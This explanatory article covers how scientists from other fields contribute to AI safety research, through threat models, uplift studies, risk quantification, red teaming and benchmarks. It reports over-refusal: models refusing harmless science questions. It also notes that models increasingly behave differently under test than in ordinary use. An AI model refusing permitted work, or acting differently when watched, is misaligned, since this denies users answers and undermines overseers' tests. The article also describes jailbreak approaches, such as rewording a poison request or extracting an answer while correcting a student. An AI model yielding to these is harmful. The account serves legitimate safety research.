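# How Scientists from Other Fields Contribute to AI Safety Research

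## What domain expertise is and where AI safety research uses it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field developed within computer science, but it also draws on virologists, chemists, physicians, psychologists and mathematicians, because many of its questions are not about computers. For example, chemists can judge whether a recipe would work in a laboratory, and doctors can judge whether medical advice would hurt a patient.

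Most of this research concerns AI models, which are computer programs that turn an input into an output such as a prediction or a piece of text. Nearly all current models learn to do this from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text. The same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a question about enzymes, so no team of engineers knows enough to check its answers in every subject.

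Researchers' two main concerns are misuse and unintended behaviour. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Unintended behaviour is when the model itself goes wrong, for example by giving false advice or, at the extreme, by operating outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, calls these "malicious use" and "malfunctions". It adds systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, which come from how society changes around AI. However, its definition of a safe AI system mentions only misuse and malfunction.

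Engineers reach the limits of their own knowledge soonest in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. How much help is meaningful depends on where novices fail in the laboratory, which biologists have some idea of but most programmers do not.

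### The working vocabulary

A *threat model* is a description of who could cause a harm, what steps they would take, and which of those steps AI could make easier. A simple one might involve a fraudster who wants to empty pensioners' bank accounts. He needs a list of targets, a convincing story and many hours on the telephone. An AI model could write the story and do most of the calling.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. For example, a benchmark might consist of two hundred multiple-choice questions on laboratory accidents, scored by the share answered correctly. *Red teaming* is a structured attempt to find harmful or faulty behaviour in a system. A chemist might reword a request for a poison until the model stops refusing, then report the wording that worked.

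*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Suppose 50 students try to repair a machine with only a web browser for help, and 20 succeed. Another 50 have the browser and a model, and 30 succeed. The success rate is 40% without the model and 60% with it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. Uplift is expensive to measure because it requires human participants and a comparison group, but it is much closer than a benchmark score to what a threat model describes.

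### Facts, tacit knowledge and methods

Here, a *domain expert* is someone with training and experience in a field other than machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data. Domain experts can contribute facts, tacit knowledge or research methods. A project that lacks one of these gains little from more of another, so they are worth distinguishing.

Domain expertise includes knowledge of facts found in textbooks and papers, such as the lethal dose of a toxin or the way two drugs interact. These facts matter when judging whether a model's answer is true. They are also the part of an expert's knowledge that is easiest to get elsewhere, because anyone with access to a library can look them up and language models have learned from much of the same literature.

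*Tacit knowledge* is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. An experienced cell biologist may see that a culture is unhealthy before any measurement confirms it, but struggle to explain how. Much of the disagreement about misuse concerns this kind of skill. If the hard part of making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, a model that only repeats documents adds little danger, but one that can talk a beginner through the hard part adds a lot. To find out which is the case, researchers first have to know what the hard part is, so they need people who have done comparable work.

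Methods are the precautions that researchers in a discipline have developed to avoid fooling themselves. A clinical researcher who knows nothing about viruses or neural networks still knows how to assign participants to groups at random, how many participants a trial needs, and why to choose the measure of success before seeing the results. Of the three parts of domain expertise, methods transfer most easily between fields, because much the same trial design works for a drug, a school reading scheme or a chatbot.

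### Doing the work and talking about it

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began in the mid-1990s to spend long periods among physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors. By the end of the decade he was having technical arguments with them, although he was not a physicist. He and his colleague Robert Evans developed a theory of expertise from this experience. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes *contributory expertise*, which is enough to contribute to a field's science, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do.

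Interactional expertise is harder to get than it sounds. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the big instruments required, and that their extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the big instruments would use a different optical configuration, and whether that could introduce new noise. "Of course," said Barish, but he considered such noise a technical nuisance, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins warned his readers that a clear explanation had probably left them feeling that they knew as much as he did, but they did not unless they could have thought of a reply as good as his.

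Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a question-and-answer test before a panel of judges. He had by then spent nearly a decade in the field, and the test conditions still helped him because the rules barred mathematical questions, nobody asked about his doctoral supervisor, and editors removed obvious signs of style from the dialogues.

Expertise gained from reading ranks lower. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, describes a scale that starts with "beer-mat expertise", enough for a pub quiz, and rises through popular science to the original research papers. A set of reading notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), calls knowledge of the papers "primary source knowledge" and adds that it may miss what is important to the field. Collins's example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have the first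 experimental evidence of a gravitational wave, a claim other physicists came to dismiss. Physics Today's *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?* recounts the point from a later book by Collins that anyone with an internet connection could now read Weber's papers, but only a member of the specialist community can put them in context.

A machine-learning engineer who has read a few hundred virology papers has primary source knowledge. If she writes a benchmark to test whether models could help with dangerous work on viruses, she will write questions whose answers are in the papers, because that is all the virology she knows. She cannot know which published procedures virologists privately distrust, or which step a paper skips because everyone in the field already knows it. Her benchmark may be very difficult and still measure the wrong thing. After some years among virologists, she might gain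 interactional expertise. Collins and Evans think that peer review would be impossible without it, and that managers of technical projects rely on it.

A virologist who has never used a language model has the opposite problem. He is a contributory expert who knows which mistakes ruin beginners' experiments, but he may not suspect that the model's training data included his test question and its answer. Bengio and colleagues call this data contamination, and it inflates scores. He may also take one refusal as proof that the model will never answer, or assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish between the two more often.

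Neither of them should write the test alone, but they don't both need to learn the other's field. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one of them has interactional expertise in the other's subject, and that this group is then responsible for combining it. They draw on Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The farmers knew the ecology of their sheep and how rainwater behaved on the fells, and they had farmed for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. They didn't need to learn radiation science, but the scientists needed to learn enough about sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew, and were reluctant to do so. In such a case, Collins and Evans add, a go-between should speak for the farmers. AIDS activists in the United States did something similar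 for patients once they had learned the language of clinical trials.

This suggests that whichever of the engineer and the virologist can learn faster should learn the other's skills, and that is probably the virologist. He can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, although learning to interpret a score will take him longer. Nobody can gain ten years of laboratory experience by reading papers. Some experts change fields altogether. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community, learned its language, and acted as emissaries of their old field instead of continuing to practise it. A biologist who takes a permanent post at an AI company is in a similar position. Her knowledge may also fade. Collins and Evans suspect that fluency in a field decays without regular contact with people who practise it, though they say that the idea needs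 testing.

Collins and Evans claim that conversation can teach a person to understand a practice but not to do it. This bears directly on misuse because, if they are right, a novice who could only talk to a model would understand virology long before he could do any. They call the strongest version of the claim about understanding a bold conjecture and admit that it may be wrong. The claim about practice is less reassuring than it looks, because a novice with a model can also try the work, describe his failures to the model and try again. Only an experiment with real novices can show how much this helps.

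### Early calls for other disciplines

Well before current language models existed, some people argued that AI needed other disciplines. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, held a workshop in April 2016 at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, with Gary Marchant, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman as co-chairs. *Silo Busting in AI Research* (Davey, 2016) reports that the guests included philosophers, specialists in engineering ethics and resilience engineering, and people from the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. The aim was to show them that others were working on similar problems. A second workshop that October dealt with value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Some participants thought the problem was nearly solved, while others doubted that anyone could solve it. Wallach remarked that social scientists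 and philosophers tend to overplay the difficulties and computer scientists tend to underplay them. The first workshop led to a pilot project on international governance, but he thought its most valuable results would be hard to quantify. The article is part of a Future of Life Institute series about AI safety grants and includes no outside assessment.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made a narrower case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). One way to align a model is to ask people many questions about which actions or answers are better, and to train the model on their replies. When people are biased or lack the knowledge to answer well, the model learns their errors. Finding out how well people judge, and how to help them judge better, requires experiments on people, and Irving and Askell did not think that training in machine learning was enough to run them. They wanted psychologists,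 cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists, as well as neuroscientists and lawyers.

Irving and Askell's main example was *debate*, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge, who knows less than the systems do, picks the winner. The method depends on honesty being the winning strategy. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would correct the mistakes of a strong judge and magnify those of a weak one, but they did not know which kind most people are. So they proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge.

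Irving and Askell's own informal attempts at debate ran into problems that experimental psychologists deal with all the time, which shows why they wanted help. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater lied, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of the result because a judge could expose a human liar by demanding as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and that trick might not work on a machine. In another attempt, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

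The paper was a call for collaborators and reported no full experiment. Irving and Askell conceded that they lacked the experience outside machine learning to specify all the experiments they needed, and they wrote in OpenAI's announcement of the paper that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers. One of their reasons for seeking social scientists was that AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so people had to stand in for them. That reason no longer applies because current models argue fluently, but the doubts about the judge remain.

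Around the same time, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo listed 30 questions that he thought were useful to technical safety work and that would probably require expertise outside AI. He asked which techniques for studying animal brains might help explain AI models, what it takes to build microchips and data centres, and what AI developers could learn from the strict standards of aerospace engineering. He gave priority to questions about the safety problems themselves, such as what it means to call a system goal-directed, and thought researchers from many academic backgrounds could make progress on them. A later essay, *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, names dozens of relevant disciplines and argues that shallow familiarity with all of them is not enough. It recommends teams whose members each know a few in depth. This is consistent with Collins and Evans's view that reading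 alone gives a low level of expertise.

These calls were for people who study minds, societies and values, not for virologists or chemists, because their writers were thinking far more about unintended behaviour than about misuse. Demand for specialists in pathogens and poisons grew as models improved at science and governments began to test them. Britain does this testing through the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the United States through what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

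### The tasks in order

Outside experts now take part in most stages of AI safety research. They help choose which harms to study by drawing up a threat model and deciding which of its steps are worth testing. They write the test questions and the *answer key*, the answers that a benchmark counts as correct. When an answer is too long or open-ended for a key, physicians or mathematicians grade it themselves or write criteria for others to apply. Trials with people usually come after written tests, because they cost far more and researchers need to know beforehand which tasks are worth the money. Specialists also estimate the probability of harms that no one can test directly. Mathematicians contribute to theory about how models learn and how a person or another program could check them. This theoretical work can go on alongside the other stages because it doesn't depend on a particular model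 or test.

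## Deciding which harms to test for

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, hosts a conference every two years on how new science could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. In 2021 it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses machine learning to look for new drugs, to talk about how someone might misuse software like its own. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) acknowledge in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the company had never considered the question.

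The company's software proposes molecules and scores them, normally marking down any that look poisonous. For the conference, the researchers reversed that preference. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether they could be made. Two of the researchers, Fabio Urbina and the chief executive Sean Ekins, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

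Specialists could have foreseen this. Chris von Csefalvay, a critic of the paper, writes in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that almost anyone in computational drug design knows that software built to minimise toxicity can also maximise it. But drug designers had spent their careers trying to avoid toxicity, and because they worked on computers, they thought of security as a matter for laboratories that handle dangerous material. Even projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not worried the company's staff. People outside the field who discussed the harms of AI talked mostly about privacy, discrimination and crime, and few of them knew how drug-discovery software scores a molecule. Knowledge of the software and concern about AI's harms came together only when arms-control specialists asked a question. Ekins recalls in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the company wrote the paper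 with two experts in dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and that publication took many months and several rounds of review.

Critics accepted the result but doubted it mattered much. Von Csefalvay pointed out that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make, and that many promising drugs fail for this reason. He also saw no need for new chemical weapons when the old ones work. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in a column in The Japan Times (2022), agreed that an attacker would find it easier to use a known compound. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that experience in such programmes has repeatedly shown that what is possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing candidates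 so quickly could still speed up the process. The objection about feasibility concerned the software of 2022 and could become outdated, whereas Lowe's doesn't depend on how good the software is.

### From a worry to a threat model

The critics were asking which step stops people from making chemical weapons, and they thought it was not designing a molecule. A threat model makes this question testable. "AI could help someone make a weapon" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who the person is, what they can already do and what help they need.

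Specialists begin by identifying who might cause the harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) recounts Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI would be dangerous if it gave the necessary skills to people who want to use such a weapon. On this view, the person to worry about is a novice with bad intentions, and a test showing that a model helps a professor work faster is little evidence of how much it would help that novice.

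*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes in full the AI company Anthropic's separate thresholds for different actors. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic provisionally treated its Claude Opus 4 model as having crossed it. The higher threshold covers help for more capable actors, such as teams with expert support, whose weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that a later model, Opus 4.7, had not reached it. A model could help a novice a great deal but an expert team hardly at all, because the team already knows what the novice needs to learn.

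The next task is to list the steps between the actor's intention and the harm. Specialists can draw on past attacks, failed weapons programmes and their own experience of legitimate work that resembles a step. This history is still useful because the concern was that AI models would make parts of a known route to biological weapons easier. As Chin noted in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), nobody had credibly claimed that the models were suggesting unknown routes.

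A risk model can miss routes to harm even when outside specialists help to develop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses one developer's published risk model for biological and chemical weapons, which divides the work into planning, circumvention, materials and methods. The developer drew up these steps with specialists from four organisations, including the American research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The assessors praised the developer for publishing the model and naming the experts, but gave its risk modelling only 31%. They thought the model was more a set of places to intervene than a chain of causes, and it covered only one route to harm.

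Specialists then use their tacit knowledge to mark the bottleneck, the step at which most attempts fail. Researchers can also look for bottlenecks by how many resources each step takes. In a study of cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

The last question is whether AI makes the bottleneck easier to pass. For example, if beginners fail because they cannot tell why an experiment went wrong, researchers should test whether a model can diagnose failed experiments. In *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American non-profit, recommended first defining which capabilities would be dangerous and then designing tests for them. It also wanted experts to help identify the hazards, choose the assessment method and judge the results.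 Because a detailed account of what makes a weapon hard to build could help someone build one, the consortium advised making thresholds only as specific as testing requires.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Even when a threat model identifies the right bottleneck, people can still disagree about how much AI matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) offers a six-step procedure for estimating this. The researchers work at SaferAI, which studies the management of AI risks, and they borrowed much of the procedure from industries such as nuclear power. They define risk as how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, multiplied by the probability that the sequence succeeds and by the damage it does.

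They start by choosing *scenarios*, each a combination of an actor, a target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity, the lists they used gave 560 combinations, far too many to study. They dropped the implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favoured scenarios similar to past attacks, along with a few new ones that AI might make possible.

The second step is to *break each scenario into parts* that an expert can estimate: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attempt. Smaller parts are easier to estimate and to match to a test. But if the parts are too small, experts may imagine different ways of carrying them out, and the combined estimate may not match any attack that could really happen.

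Return to the fraudster who preys on pensioners, now with invented numbers. He has to reach his target, keep her on the line, persuade her to send money and get the payment past her bank. The third step of the procedure is to estimate the *baseline*, the risk when nobody uses AI. Suppose that his chances at the four stages are 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, each assuming that he has passed the one before. His chance of succeeding on any one call is

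0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

If a fraudster makes 1,000 calls a year, succeeds on 2% of them and takes £5,000 each time, he will on average defraud 20 people of £100,000 in total. The main limit on how much he steals is how often he can persuade the people he calls.

Murray and colleagues take baseline figures from historical rates and incident reports where they can, and have at least one specialist review each scenario. To see whether one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, was paying attention, they changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting planted errors is easier than knowing the right value.

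In the fourth step, the researchers look for *indicators* of what an AI model can do. They use benchmarks because these are cheap and work on many models, whereas results from red teaming or trials with human participants apply to one model and soon go out of date. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble a step in the scenario and is hard enough that the best models do not already score near the maximum. Specialists check the resemblance, and the researchers then rank the tasks by difficulty. For the fraudster, an indicator might be a series of increasingly difficult persuasion exercises.

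The fifth step is to ask experts to translate benchmark scores into probabilities of harm. Given the hardest task a model can do more than nine times in ten, they estimate how likely an attacker with that model is to succeed at this stage. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, which gives a rough curve from benchmark performance to probability. When a new model comes out, researchers can use its score to read a probability off the curve without gathering the experts again.

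To collect the answers, Murray and colleagues use a version of the *Delphi procedure*, a way of combining expert judgements that limits the influence of whoever speaks first or loudest. Experts first make their estimates alone. They then see and discuss one another's estimates and revise their own in private, and the organisers combine the revised figures. For each estimate, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Thinking about both ends of the range makes people less overconfident. The organisers also provide practice questions and bring in skilled forecasters to challenge the experts' reasoning, because a virologist or a hacker may never have estimated a probability before.

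Suppose the experts conclude that a model would raise the fraudster's chance of persuading his target from 0.1 to 0.3. The table compares this model with one that only helps him reach people.

| | Reach | Keep talking | Persuade | Pass the bank | Overall | Victims per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20 |
| AI helps him persuade | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.3** | 0.5 | 0.06 | 60 |
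| AI helps him reach people | **1.0** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 25 |

In both cases AI adds 0.2 to one probability. At the bottleneck this triples the risk, from £100,000 a year to £300,000. At the easiest stage it raises the risk by only a quarter, to £125,000, even though the fraudster now reaches everyone he calls. A perfect score on a test of the wrong stage could therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

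AI can also increase the number of attempts. If the model that helps the fraudster persuade people also makes most of his calls, allowing him to reach 5,000 calls a year, he will defraud 300 people, 15 times as many as before. A test of the model's persuasiveness would detect only the threefold increase that comes from persuasion.

The final step is to *carry the uncertainty through* to the total. If the experts put the new chance of persuasion between 0.15 and 0.5, then with 1,000 calls and the other figures fixed, there would be between 30 and 100 victims a year. In a real model every figure is uncertain, so Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a plausible value for each figure, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. This gives a range of totals and the likelihood of each. In each run they take all the values from the same expert's estimates,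 to avoid combining one person's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about attackers.

If the fraudster has several independent ways to defraud the same person, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failure. For example, if a phone call succeeds 6% of the time and an email 2%, both fail with a probability of 0.94 × 0.98, or about 0.92, so at least one succeeds about 8% of the time.

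### What the numbers leave out

Numbers make a threat model easier to prove wrong. If researchers predict that a model will increase fraud losses tenfold and losses stay flat, they know to look for a mistake. A prediction that the model will "significantly" help fraudsters is much harder to check, and Anthropic's thresholds use that word. The version of Anthropic's policy that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* examines also no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

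But the total is only as accurate as the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues also do not model how the chance of success affects the number of people who try. In the example, fraud that succeeds three times as often would probably attract more fraudsters, which would make the tripled total too low. The procedure is also likely to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, which its creators think need separate treatment. It is weakest on attacks that nobody has tried, because it favours scenarios that have happened before.

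All these weaknesses matter more for biological weapons than for fraud. There have been few biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline, though their rarity limits how high it can be, and the worst outcomes are extreme. So far the procedure has been thoroughly tested only in cybersecurity, but its creators believe it would work for biology. They expect to find fewer people who know both biology and AI than people who know both computer security and AI, and one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save that time, they have tried using language models to simulate the experts. The simulated estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups, but this doesn't show which group was right.

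### Whether chemistry needs its own specialists

Many threat models group chemical and biological weapons together. Anthropic's thresholds cover both, and the report by Bengio and colleagues discusses them in a single section. This grouping affects who gets invited to draw up the steps and find the bottleneck.

It makes sense to combine chemical and biological testing because the two fields share laboratory techniques and both cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used one diagram to show product development in both fields and noted that this process parallels the making of weapons. Testers in both fields also struggle to capture tacit knowledge in written questions. A joint team can build secure testing software once and share its few specialists.

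The argument for separating chemical from biological harms is that different things limit them. Some pathogens multiply and spread after release, so biologists pay close attention to transmission. The harm a chemical can do is limited by how much of it someone makes and releases, because it does not reproduce. Making a large amount of a chemical is a different problem from making a little, and a biologist may not know what usually goes wrong at that scale. The critics of Urbina and colleagues raised a related point when they asked whether anyone could make the molecules at a reasonable cost.

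Tests for chemical harms may also need to differ from tests for biological ones. Biologists can often organise questions around particular organisms, but a chemical's danger depends heavily on the quantity, the conditions and the intended use, and many legitimate industries handle hazardous materials. A quiz about 500 dangerous chemicals would show whether a model recognises them, but not whether it could help someone with the difficult parts of the work.

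Work that covers both chemical and biological threats tends to put biology first. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives priority to biological threats and includes chemical ones "for comprehensive coverage". In its response to a US government request about "chem-bio" models, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium wrote mostly about biosecurity, but it warned that a threshold designed for models of proteins might not suit models of small molecules, which include most drugs and nerve agents.

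Biology arguably deserves more of the money, since a pandemic could kill far more people than any likely chemical attack, but chemists should still write the chemical threat model. The two fields should share software and security, but each should identify its own bottlenecks. Their results should also be reported separately, because if a company announces that a model has crossed a joint threshold, outsiders cannot tell which kind of weapon caused the concern.

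### Looking for harms that nobody listed

A threat model covers only harms that someone has thought of, however carefully specialists draw it up. Red teaming is partly a way to find the harms they missed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. American strategists used the same colour for the Soviet Union during the Cold War. After the attacks of September 2001, the US military set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions, having learned how damaging it was when everyone in an organisation thought alike.

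Majumdar and colleagues think that AI companies still use red teams to attack models but have dropped much of the questioning of assumptions that red teaming used to involve. Companies typically give testers a finished model and ask them to make it misbehave. A red team in the older sense would start before anyone built the model, and ask what the developers had taken for granted and how the system might fail when people used it. It would include lawyers, ethicists and domain experts as well as engineers.

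Domain experts are useful even in the narrower exercise because they can follow up a surprising answer. Google once asked specialists to judge its models' replies to 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A fixed set like that can only reveal problems its writers anticipated. A chemist exploring freely might notice that a model refuses a direct question but reveals the answer while correcting a student's mistake, and then try the same approach on other subjects. Urbina and colleagues did much the same with their own software and found a harm that nobody had listed.

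The results depend heavily on who does the testing. A team of virologists will find problems in virology, but if it reports none in chemistry, the developer can't conclude that there are none. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red teamers employed by companies know little about languages, cultures, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. It also matters who employs the testers. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium observed that an independent team may give a better idea of what an outsider could exploit, while a developer can direct testers to the weaknesses it already suspects.

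A more basic problem is that reports of red teaming rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). If a chemist gets a model to explain something dangerous that is also in any university library, she has found a fault in the model's safeguards, but the model may not have added to the threat.

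Red teamers also tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, without finding out whether anyone could use it. This shows that the AI model will discuss a step in a threat model, but not that it helps a particular actor complete that step. Vaccaro and colleagues note that experts disagree widely about how much AI adds to biological risk, so expert judgement alone cannot settle whether it does help. Published accounts of red teaming are often too brief for anyone else to repeat the exercise.

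A partial remedy is to give a second specialist the same task with an ordinary search engine instead of the model, and to record how far each specialist gets and how long it takes. Even this would be weak evidence of how much the model helps novices, since specialists can fill in missing steps and spot a model's mistakes without noticing.

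## Writing test questions with specialists

Once researchers have used a threat model to identify the step where most people fail, they need to find out whether an AI model could help with it. They usually start with a benchmark, which is cheaper than a trial. SecureBio tries to measure one capability with each test, as Bryce Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Its researchers can combine several tests to cover one route to harm, and recombine them if the threat changes.

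### From a skill to a finished question

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a model for this kind of test. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that specialists could answer but clever outsiders could not, even with unrestricted web access. They hoped the questions would help researchers study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving and Askell hoped debate would solve the same problem.

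The first step is to define a skill narrow enough to write questions about, such as "can work out why a routine experiment failed" rather than "knows molecular biology". The second is to recruit writers who have done the work recently enough to remember what goes wrong. GPQA's question writers had doctorates or were studying for them.

Suppose a biologist drafts a question about PCR, a method of copying DNA. In the question, a student finds copies of her target DNA even in the tube to which she added no DNA, and the test-taker must choose what she should replace first. The biologist's answer is the reagents, because stray DNA has probably got into one of them. He also writes three wrong options and explains why each is wrong.

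A second specialist then answers the question without seeing the answer key. She chooses the pipettes, which are the usual cause in her laboratory. If she had seen the key first, she would probably have accepted it as reasonable. The biologist realises that his question has two defensible answers, so he adds that the student has already tried newly opened reagents and changes the key to the pipettes. GPQA's writers revised their questions after one specialist had commented, and another specialist answered the new version.

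Non-specialists with a search engine try the question next. If they find the answer, a model that gives the same answer adds little to what anyone with a browser can already do. For GPQA, three specialists from other fields tried each question, spending more than half an hour on it on average. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Specialists in the right field got 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised once they saw the answer. This gap suggests that the questions require specialist training. But outsiders also fail when the answer key is wrong, so a specialist still has to answer each question without seeing the key.

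Writers can also give the answer away by accident, for example by making the correct option the longest. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for this. Each question shows a molecule or a reaction and asks which part of it explains an observed effect. Every wrong option names a part that is in the picture and gives a plausible reason why it might cause the effect. When the researchers removed the pictures but kept the words, the scores of three leading models fell from 74–79% to 20–25%, no better than guessing.

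After the revisions, the organisers decide which questions to keep private so that they stay out of models' training data. Rein and colleagues published their questions but asked readers not to post examples online. Finally, specialists take the finished test under stated conditions, and their score becomes the expert baseline.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. By the end of 2025, according to their developers, the leading models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders did not.

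### Biology, chemistry and mathematics

In biology, the difficulty is testing practical skill with written questions. LAB-Bench, released in 2024 by the research organisation FutureHouse, asks models to interpret figures and troubleshoot laboratory protocols. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than questions about textbook facts are, but the model still only has to give an answer.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI model can do a piece of work. It is designed for *agents*, AI models that can use software tools and carry out a task in many steps. One task is to design DNA fragments that fit together, and another is to program a laboratory robot. The third is a design problem with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the team withheld its instructions. The agent gets programming tools and submits a file when it finishes. A program checks the file against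 a list of criteria, so the team could run each model ten times on every task without marking files by hand. The three tasks correspond to steps on one route to harm, as a threat model requires. However, an agent can complete most of the work by writing code, so a high score is weaker evidence about the parts of biology that involve no programming.

Chemists can produce questions in bulk from large databases of compounds and their properties. ChemBench (Mirza and colleagues, 2025) has 2,788 questions, and the best models outscored the best of the chemists who took part. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has about 250,000 questions across seven fields. Its team made over 90% of them by inserting database entries into some 15,000 templates, which language models wrote and the team checked by hand. A typical question names a compound and asks for its main health hazards.

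This gives wide coverage, but no chemist judged whether each question was important. The questions are better suited to testing whether a model gives safe advice, such as which drugs a patient should not combine, than whether it could help someone make a weapon.

Zhu and colleagues also separate questions a model should answer from requests it should refuse. Their working rule is that a model should not refuse to give information that anyone can get from public websites or databases. Across 24 models, accuracy on the questions ranged from 32% to 80%, and the rate of safe responses to the requests ranged from 16% to 65%. Refusals can lower accuracy even when a model knows the answer. GPT-5.2 scored 81% on medical knowledge but 26% on biology, where a small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 56%. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to know so much less biology than Qwen3-8B. The team found that models often refused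 harmless questions, so GPT-5.2 probably declined to answer many of the biology questions.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, left refused attempts out of the average, so one model's perfect score on the DNA design task is based on at most half of its attempts. Their method suits readers who want to know what a model could do without its safeguards, but anyone who wants to know what users will actually get needs an average that includes refusals.

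Mathematical skill can be tested without a laboratory, and a computer can check many of the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can verify and a model is unlikely to guess. Outsiders with a search engine are little help in testing these problems, because they are new and hardly anyone could solve them. A second specialist to check the answer key is also hard to find. For a problem at the edge of research, only a few people in the world may be qualified, and the check could take them days.

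### How good is an expert?

What counts as "expert level" depends on whom the researchers recruit and what they let those people do, but developers and journalists often report that a model has reached it as if it were a fixed mark.

For their baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They paid $200 a task, allowed up to five hours and banned help from AI, enforcing the ban partly with screenshots. Between 9 and 13 people provided scores for each task, and they worked 175 hours in total. Their mean scores on the three tasks were 33%, 22% and 20%. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it.

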